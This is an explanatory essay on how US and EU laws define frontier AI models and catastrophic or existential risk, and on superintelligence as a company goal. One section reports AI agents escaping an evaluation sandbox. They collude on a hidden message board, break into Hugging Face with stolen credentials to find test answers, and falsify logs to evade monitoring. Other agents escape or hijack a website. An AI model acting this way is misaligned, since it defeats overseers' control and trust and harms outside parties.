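In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses in many contexts. The model also had to perform very well at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, or be one that could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards.

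This is close to the definition that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed three months earlier, and it has the same weakness, because someone has to judge what a model "could" do. The order therefore also used a number. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes 10^26 operations as the order's reporting threshold. The number was explicitly temporary in a provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Until the commerce secretary set better technical conditions, officials were to treat a model as potentially useful for hacking if it needed more than 10^26 operations and trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

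President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released the next month, so no publicly released model is known to have exceeded that threshold while the order was in force.

California's bill SB 1047 used the same number and added a cost threshold. The June 2024 draft, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The developer would estimate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training.

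The cost test meant that the computing threshold would rise as chips became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million one year and $50 million a few years later, a developer could then use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. This would have protected smaller companies from a growing burden, but it would also have exempted models no safer than those the bill had previously covered.

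The draft also covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune, or further train, a covered model. From 2027 a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, could have changed both computing figures by regulation, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure. The committee described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist" eight months before Grok-3 came out.

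Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". SB 53, the successor he signed on September 29, 2025, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, although his request sounds like a call to measure what models can do.

### SB 53's two filters

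SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. In the definitions reproduced by the California Department of Technology, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", which are calculations on whole numbers or decimals. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes by the developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to and intends to use that much computing, so the definition can apply to a company before training ends.

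The law also separates developers by revenue, defining a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer has to publish a short report when it releases a frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only the large ones have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage. They also have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

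Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford the paperwork, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. Suppose a startup raises $2 billion from investors, has no sales, and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations only for its own research. It doesn't have to publish a framework or tell the state about the model's risks, and it doesn't owe a release report because it never releases the model. Its main duties are to report critical incidents and to avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because the threshold uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose revenue grows from $400 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large developer until January 2028.

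Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. Legislators raised the revenue threshold, originally $100 million, to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The most important change affecting the definition was in who could update it. SB 1047 would have given this power to a regulator, and an early version of SB 53 gave it to the state's attorney general. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

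The law sensibly requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders could verify it. Few other definitions of advanced AI come with such a requirement.

But the law requires the department to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests raising the threshold as models grow. A model could then fall outside the law while remaining just as dangerous, as with the relative definitions of 2023. The department could avoid this by recommending a higher threshold for new models only.

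### New York and the European Union

New York began with its own definition and later adopted California's. The legislature's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing to train. The New York State Senate's text also included any model made from one of these by "knowledge distillation", which means using a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the clause applied to distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million.

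Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, having already agreed on changes with the legislature. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and adopted California's definitions almost word for word, leaving out distillation. It also replaced a test based on compute spending with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

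The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is stricter than California's in some other ways. For instance, developers have 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold and uses it only as a presumption. Its strictest category for general models, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also add models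 that fall below the threshold.

The EU treats training compute as evidence of a model's ability, while California and New York use it to define a frontier model. A company in California can't exempt its model by showing that it is weak, and the state can't regulate a powerful model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below its threshold. The American approach is easier to apply because nobody has to compare models. The European approach handles exceptions better, but its compute threshold no longer fits its definition. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 2023 is still presumed to qualify, though it no longer comes close to matching the best models.

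### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, takes another approach. It tells agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models (Federal Register, 2026; heise online, *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*). They must then set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, makes the decision after consulting other officials.

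The order is narrower than the word "frontier" suggests because models are tested only on hacking and related skills. A model that was very good at designing biological viruses but poor at finding software flaws would presumably not qualify. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a shift from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model". Officials had until August 1 to do so.

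The order describes a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The heise online article overstates this, saying the government is to have new frontier models exclusively for 30 days before anyone else. The order also says the section may not be read as permitting a mandatory licence. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies.

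In practice, the government has gone further than this voluntary framework. By July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the secrecy of the test matters much more than it would under a voluntary scheme.

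### Two models with the same skill

A hypothetical developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, which makes it better at solving problems. California counts both stages, so the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes this a frontier model, although neither stage alone would exceed the 10^26 threshold. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 might not have covered it, because the pretrained model was below the threshold and the draft's fine-tuning clause applied only to models already above it.

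The same company then trains a new, smaller model on the large model's outputs, using 2 × 10^25 operations. A rival does the same with 5 × 10^24. Suppose all three models score identically on every test, including tests of dangerous skills.

| Rule | Large model, 1.1 × 10^26 | Company's small model, 2 × 10^25 | Rival's small model, 5 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | Unclear | No | No |
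| RAISE Act as first passed | Yes, if compute cost over $100 million | Yes, if the large model counts and the copy cost over $5 million | Yes, on the same conditions |
| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Presumed | Presumed | Only if the Commission designates it |
| Executive Order 14409 | Depends on a classified score | Same answer | Same answer |

Under SB 53, the company would have to publish a risk assessment for the large model but could release the small one without any report, even though the two are equally dangerous. The small model might count as a frontier model if the company had made it by cutting down the large one, since that could be a "material modification", but the company trained a new model instead. The EU's lower threshold automatically covers the company's small model but not the rival's. The Commission could still designate the rival's model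 if it learned about the model.

The NSA's test is the only one in the table that must treat all three models alike, because it measures skill directly. New York's original clause would have come close using public criteria, but it would have been hard to enforce. A regulator would have had to show that a model learned from another model's outputs, which are now all over the internet, and that the two had similar abilities. Hochul's complaint about specificity may have been partly justified, although the legislature could have tightened the clause instead of dropping it.

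### How many models each line catches

In a list last revised around mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that 33 publicly known models had taken at least 10^25 operations to train, and it could not rule out another 22. Its published estimates exceeded 10^26 for only two models, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch labelled speculative). The EU's 10^25 threshold therefore covered many more models than California's 10^26 threshold, and it included the original GPT-4, which was by then more than two years old.

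Sources disagree on whether any model fell into California's category. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no model at the time met the threshold, which it puts several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. Epoch's estimates contradict this. They place the two models above the threshold and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, less than a factor of two below it.

A disagreement like this is possible because developers often don't disclose their training compute, and SB 53 doesn't require them to. The release report must include the model's supported languages and intended uses but not the number that determines whether the law applies. Outsiders have to estimate it, sometimes from how well a model does on tests. When Epoch AI checked this method on models whose true compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size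 around the GPT-4.5 figure gives a range from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, so an outsider can't tell whether the model is above California's threshold. The simplest improvement to SB 53 would be to require developers to publish the number, or at least tell the state.

The number of models above the threshold should grow quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It assumed that the compute of the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the compute of the largest run would be less than a twentieth of the largest run's compute two years later.

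Lawmakers could define the legal threshold relative to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would catch a steady 14 to 16 models in its median forecast, with a range of 6 to 35. This would keep the regulator's workload stable. However, a developer would need to know how much computing its rivals had used, which they may keep secret, and the law would stop covering older dangerous models.

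A growing list of models is less of a problem for California than for Europe because SB 53 also filters by company revenue. Two hundred models in 2030 might still come from a dozen or so large companies. Brookings estimated that the law covered five to eight companies when it was new.

### How well compute tracks ability

Epoch's check on its method of estimating training compute from test scores also suggests that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, took 1.0 × 10^24 operations to train but scored about as well as a typical model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. Another Chinese model, Qwen-2.5 72B, took 7.9 × 10^24, which is under the EU's threshold, but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which is over it.

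Compute is a good guide to capability when the differences are large. A model trained with 100 times the compute of another from the same year is almost certainly more capable. But a threshold also has to separate models trained with 9 × 10^25 operations from those trained with 1.1 × 10^26, and data and design can easily matter more than a gap that small.

The link between training compute and capability is also weakening. Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from fewer operations. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do much of their computing when people use them. Epoch did not apply its method to OpenAI's o1 for this reason. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls computing at this stage "inference-time compute" and argues that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one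 that makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but even a much smaller reduction would put such a model below California's threshold.

*Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to get frontier abilities while staying under a compute threshold, including heavy use of inference, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model. SB 53 closes some of these gaps by counting all the developer's training compute, but it doesn't count inference. Brookings reports a worry that companies might deliberately stop just short of 10^26 operations. That seems unlikely for the leading companies, which have been training far above the threshold and mostly face disclosure requirements. It is more plausible for a smaller company that could reach the same ability whether or not it crossed the threshold.

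A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. Growing budgets push more models that are nowhere near the best above it, while better methods let more models stay below it even though they are as capable as those it was meant to cover.

### The alternatives

Capability tests would catch the small models in the example above, and the leading developers already use them in their safety frameworks. SB 53 makes large developers publish their capability thresholds, though it lets each company choose them. But developers can run tests only once training has begun, and a low score may mean only that the testers didn't find the right prompts. Testing every model would also be wasteful, so someone still has to decide which ones to test.

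*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends compute as an initial metric for finding models that need a closer look, and compute seems well suited to that role. The weakness of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act is that they use compute alone to decide which models they cover. Giving a regulator the power to add models below the threshold, as the European Commission can, would fix most of the problem, though developers would be less certain about whether the law covers their models.

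Another option is to regulate firms instead of models. California already does this in part, because its heavier duties depend on revenue. If the rules applied to everything a leading company builds, it couldn't avoid them by distilling a model or by stopping at 9 × 10^25 operations. Revenue is much easier to check than compute, at least for companies with published accounts. But a small firm with an excellent distilled model would escape the rules completely. Firm-based rules work best while the most dangerous models come from a few rich companies, and distillation makes it less certain that they will continue to.

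A secret test keeps companies from training their models to do well or badly on its questions. A public hacking benchmark might also show attackers which techniques the government fears most. But outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has set its threshold sensibly, whether it applies the same one to every company, or whether a political dispute influenced a decision. Developers see only what the government chooses to share. SB 53 tells California to align with federal definitions where it can, but the state couldn't adopt the NSA's because the law also asks for a definition that outsiders can verify.

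A better design would keep the test questions secret and publish the rest. The government could name the skills it tests, explain roughly how good a model has to be, and let an independent body with security clearance check the results.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has not settled on a definition either. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It followed California in putting the main duties on large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to a news report on ArcaMax. It would also have blocked some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies these as laws on AI model development, which SB 53 and the RAISE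 Act regulate.

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the sponsors introduced the draft's frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The act would define its targets largely by company. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the developer's size, including risk frameworks and independent audits. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supports the bill, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than law can, so independent verifiers would work better than fixed rules. Verifiers could adapt faster than a number in a statute, but they can only check companies that the law covers, so they would not check a dangerous startup that fell below the size threshold.

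Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills as of December 4, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. Measured ability would matter much more than it does in the state laws, since a regulator can't justify blocking a model just because its training took a lot of computing. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

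Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing each advanced model. The boundary between covered and uncovered models matters more for a licence than for a disclosure law. A company wrongly covered by SB 53 has to publish some documents, whereas one wrongly covered by MONITOR couldn't sell its model until the government approved it. Wrongly excluding a model is also more serious, because a distilled model just outside the boundary could go on sale without review while its equally capable parent waited for approval.

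The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline in November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would go beyond individual models, putting government evaluators inside AI companies and making developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. On-site evaluators could see a company's training records and unreleased models, so they could check the compute figures that Epoch has to estimate.

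The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Regulators couldn't enforce such limits by tracking training compute alone, because a company could keep its compute constant and still make rapid progress through better algorithms, distillation or longer reasoning. They would need a measure of ability that stays comparable from one generation of models to the next.

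## Naming the danger: existential risk, loss of control and catastrophic risk

A law on dangerous AI has to define the danger as well as the models. Early writers on superintelligence worried about "existential risk", while lawmakers have mostly written about "catastrophic risk", a similar-sounding term that covers different events.

### Why permanence matters

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car affects one person, who can recover. A genocide can destroy a whole people but not humanity. An existential risk is global and beyond recovery. It threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

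In this definition, permanence matters more than the death toll. Bostrom thought a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, would be extremely horrible but not existential, because humanity could eventually recover. An empire that killed fewer people but lasted forever might qualify. One of his categories, the "bang", includes a badly programmed superintelligence that kills everyone, but others involve no extinction. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never reaches its potential, and in a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything people value.

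Bostrom argued that people learned to handle wild animals, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error. That approach can't work for a disaster from which no one can recover, so precautions have to be taken before it happens.

The definition is useful for setting priorities but would make a poor legal test. It might take centuries to learn whether a loss was permanent, and "potential" depends on what someone hopes humanity will become. Bostrom's idea of that potential included becoming "posthuman", so a million years of comfortable, ordinary human life, which many people would call a success, could count as an existential disaster.

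### The extinction statement of 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of three leading AI companies. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing it, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but none from Meta had.

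DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble saying that people can find it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. The statement clearly helped with that, because it became harder to dismiss the worry as one that only outsiders held. But it kept only the half of Bostrom's idea that is easy to understand, extinction, and left out a world in which everyone survives but machines permanently make all the important decisions. The organisers were aware of this possibility, and in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Hendrycks listed "disempowerment" with misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks.

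The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war made it easier for a minister to take extinction seriously, but it also blurred the distinction Bostrom cared about most, between existential risks and disasters humanity can recover from. He put the Black Death in the second group and specifically excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan from the first. The signatories took on no duties, so they did not need to settle where the boundary lay.

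### California's numbers

California's SB 53 did need a boundary. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

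- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The last item puts Good and Vinge's old fear into state law. But a model that escapes without hurting anyone meets the definition only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that it will later cause harm on that scale.

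The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risk from information that is available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, and risk from lawful activity of the federal government. Harm that a model causes in combination with other software doesn't count if the model's own contribution wasn't material, and a fall in a company's share value is not property damage. The first exclusion is sensible, since a model that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little danger. The second means that a lawful federal use of AI could kill thousands of people without counting as a catastrophic risk.

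An earlier draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed that July, set the casualty figure twice as high. Lowering it made the law broader, but legislators narrowed most of the other wording.

| | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| How the harm arises | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" |
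| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model carries one out without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control that developers must report | If it causes death, injury or financial damage | If it causes death or injury |
| Stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Always reportable | Reportable if death or injury results |
| A model deceiving its developer | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit it | Reportable only if it also shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

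The last three rows come from the definition of a "critical safety incident", which also includes any harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering such an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would break the law without risking this fine.

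Legislators narrowed these definitions and raised the revenue threshold to address opposition, according to the committee's September analysis. But the act's whistleblower protections use a separate, broader definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of model weights that damages property even if nobody is hurt. An employee could therefore have legal protection for raising an incident that the company has no duty to report.

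### The European code

Companies that sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET explains that signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess it again.

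The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This description sets no minimum number of casualties and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so a company has to consider loss of control even if it can't foresee 50 victims.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that loss of control lacks agreed evaluation methods in its comments on a proposed American framework. Two companies could therefore test similar models in different ways and reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable.

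The European rules do refer to irreversible harm in one place. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm BCLP, signatories have two days to report that a model has caused a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. So lawyers can write irreversibility into a reporting duty, at least for power stations and water supplies, where engineers can judge whether damage can be repaired.

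### Three disasters

Three hypothetical cases show how the definitions differ. In the first, a frontier model breaks into a network of factories on its own and causes $1.2 billion in property damage. In the second, governments and companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems over 20 years. Each step is lawful and convenient, but by the end people can't take the decisions back. In the third, a model helps someone design a virus that kills everyone.

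| Definition | $1.2 billion cyberattack | Slow transfer of decisions | Human extinction | Does it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk (Bostrom) | No, people recover | Yes, if it is permanent and drastically limits humanity's future | Yes | Yes |
| The 2023 statement | No | No | Yes | Only extinction from the rest |
| Catastrophic risk (SB 53) | Yes | No, there is no single incident | Yes, as more than 50 deaths | No, it treats the attack and extinction alike |
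| Systemic risk (EU code) | Yes, as cyber offence | Probably, as loss of control | Yes, as a biological threat | By type, not by how bad they are |

SB 53 treats both the cyberattack and human extinction as catastrophic risks but doesn't cover the slow transfer of control to AI. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes extinction and the slow transfer but not the cyberattack.

Whether California's law covers the cyberattack also depends on details that have little to do with the danger. If $300 million of the loss is a fall in the factories' share prices, only $900 million counts and the attack is below the threshold. If criminals supervise the model throughout, the cyberattack route no longer applies, though the damage is the same. If the model causes $100 million in losses at each of twelve unconnected companies, lawyers could argue over whether that is one incident or twelve.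 The July draft's phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" would have made it much easier to add the losses together.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, an incident at OpenAI tested California's wording. The company had been measuring how well its models could hack, in an isolated environment with the usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside, used it to move through OpenAI's research network, and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might be storing the answers to their test, and broke in with stolen credentials. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to the tests.

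Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a secret message board that agents had set up inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs, according to a METR investigation. Yet on August 10 Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

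For three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, Snow was almost certainly right. Nobody died or was hurt, which rules out the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control. The damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had materialized.

The clause on deception is much less clear. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading seems too broad. The exclusion covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. If the agents falsified their logs to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, the exclusion arguably doesn't apply.

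That would leave one condition, that the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Agents that can escape a company's network, coordinate in secret and attack an outside firm look like decent evidence of this, but the law doesn't define how large an increase is material. In fairness to Snow, METR and its partner Redwood Research published their findings on the agents' behaviour only in late August, after the hearing.

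The July 2025 draft would probably have covered the break-in. Its deception clause didn't require anyone to show increased risk, and its loss-of-control clause included financial damage, which Hugging Face could plausibly have shown. Under the European code, there is a good case that a signatory would have had to report the break-in within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach, though it is less certain how that deadline applies to a model in internal testing.

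In another incident, in May 2026, agents hijacked a German website, and Reuters later traced them to OpenAI. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover this either. There were no reported injuries, and nothing in the article suggests that the agents deceived OpenAI, so the deception clause wouldn't apply. Under the law, a developer can lose control of agents that then take over someone else's property without having to report it to the state.

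The exclusion for evaluations makes sense in some cases. KQED describes a test in April in which an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a sealed-off system and messaged the researcher who set the challenge. If companies had to report every success in such tests, they would have a reason to run fewer. But Mythos then went further than the researcher had asked and built its own route to the wider internet, and at that point a test becomes harder to distinguish from a real escape.

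According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed.

### The case for numbers

The best argument for California's figures is that a court can apply them. Investigators can count injured people and add up repair bills, but no prosecutor could prove that humanity's potential had been permanently reduced. Business groups that opposed the bill wanted even clearer limits. In a letter quoted by the California Legislature (2025), they called for a "brightline threshold" in the whistleblower rules and objected that phrases such as "specific and substantial danger" were inherently subjective.

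Vague terms can delay a law for years. The Institute for Security and Technology gives the example of a 2022 federal act on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the "critical" incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition.

A low threshold also covers most of the worse cases. A company that prevents its models from helping to kill 51 people with a virus also makes it harder for them to help kill everyone. For sudden disasters, putting catastrophe and extinction in one category may therefore do little harm, and it lets legislators avoid arguing about whether extinction is realistic.

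However, the figures make the definition look more exact than it is. It sets a number for how severe the harm must be but not for how likely, and developers make the first judgement about whether a risk is "foreseeable and material". Outsiders can't easily check that judgement, because California's public records law exempts both incident reports and the summaries of risks from models that companies use internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

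In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a company that promises more than the statute demands can be fined for breaking its promise. That strengthens the law, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

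### What the numbers leave out

SB 53 accounts for how severe a disaster is but not whether it is irreversible, so it treats one that society can repair in a year the same as one that it can never repair. Leaving out irreversibility was a choice, because the expert report behind the law, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), had warned that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and sometimes potentially irreversible harm. Under the law, a company could comply fully while giving a recoverable billion-dollar cyberattack the same attention as a model that nobody could ever switch off.

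The harm requirement causes a more immediate problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators decide what else to do, and recommends that California make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. Near misses are some of the best evidence available because they show what can go wrong before anyone is hurt. If the state learns of an escape only after a death or injury, it is relying on the trial and error that Bostrom thought was useless against the worst risks.

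New York's original bill handled this better. The September 2025 version required companies to report incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for its Senate sponsor told the San Francisco Public Press (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*) that this could include events that had not yet led to harm. "Increased risk" is vaguer than a death toll, but a mistaken report does much less harm than a mistaken fine or ban. Legislators could keep numerical thresholds for the heaviest duties and require a short, confidential report whenever a model gets outside its developer's control and acts on someone else's systems, whatever the damage.

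Gradual harm is harder to write into law because there is no incident to report. Thousands of decisions to let a model approve loans, review code or monitor other models could each be sensible and together lead to a loss of control. The danger depends on whether people could still reverse those decisions, so counting them wouldn't reveal much.

Large developers already send California summaries of their internal risks. Legislators could require each summary to list the safety decisions that staff have handed to models, and when someone last tested whether staff could take them back.

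## Superintelligence as a company goal

In Bostrom's 2014 book, superintelligence was mostly a danger to prepare for. By the end of 2025, the word was in the names of one company and two departments, and OpenAI was calling itself "a superintelligence research company".

### OpenAI's warning

On May 22, 2023, eight days before the extinction statement, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, published a short OpenAI post, *Governance of superintelligence*. It defines superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI", which is only as clear as the definition of AGI. They also wrote that AI systems might, within ten years, exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

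That description is less demanding than Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. It also adds an economic measure, a corporation's output, which is odd because Bostrom had ruled out corporations as superintelligences. A system could match that output largely by running many copies of itself.

The post still warned of existential risk. It proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to audit projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. Models below the threshold would need no licences or audits, so the high bar for superintelligence also kept OpenAI's existing products outside the proposed rules.

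The three founders argued for building the technology anyway because they expected enormous benefits and thought stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime. The second reason is in tension with their proposal, because an agency that can find large projects by tracking computing and energy, then restrict them, has most of what it would need to stop them. They could reply that companies would accept inspection more readily than a ban, and that falling costs would eventually let small projects go undetected.

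### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on the danger of superintelligence. In a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it used the term "rather than AGI to stress a much higher capability level". The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, described systems "much smarter than us", without mentioning particular fields or the best human brains. They warned that such systems could lead to human disempowerment or extinction.

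The term "superintelligence" was useful here because it identified a specific research problem. Developers were aligning models partly by having people judge their answers, and people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it with vast amounts of computing power to help align stronger systems. The team would test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether it could detect them.

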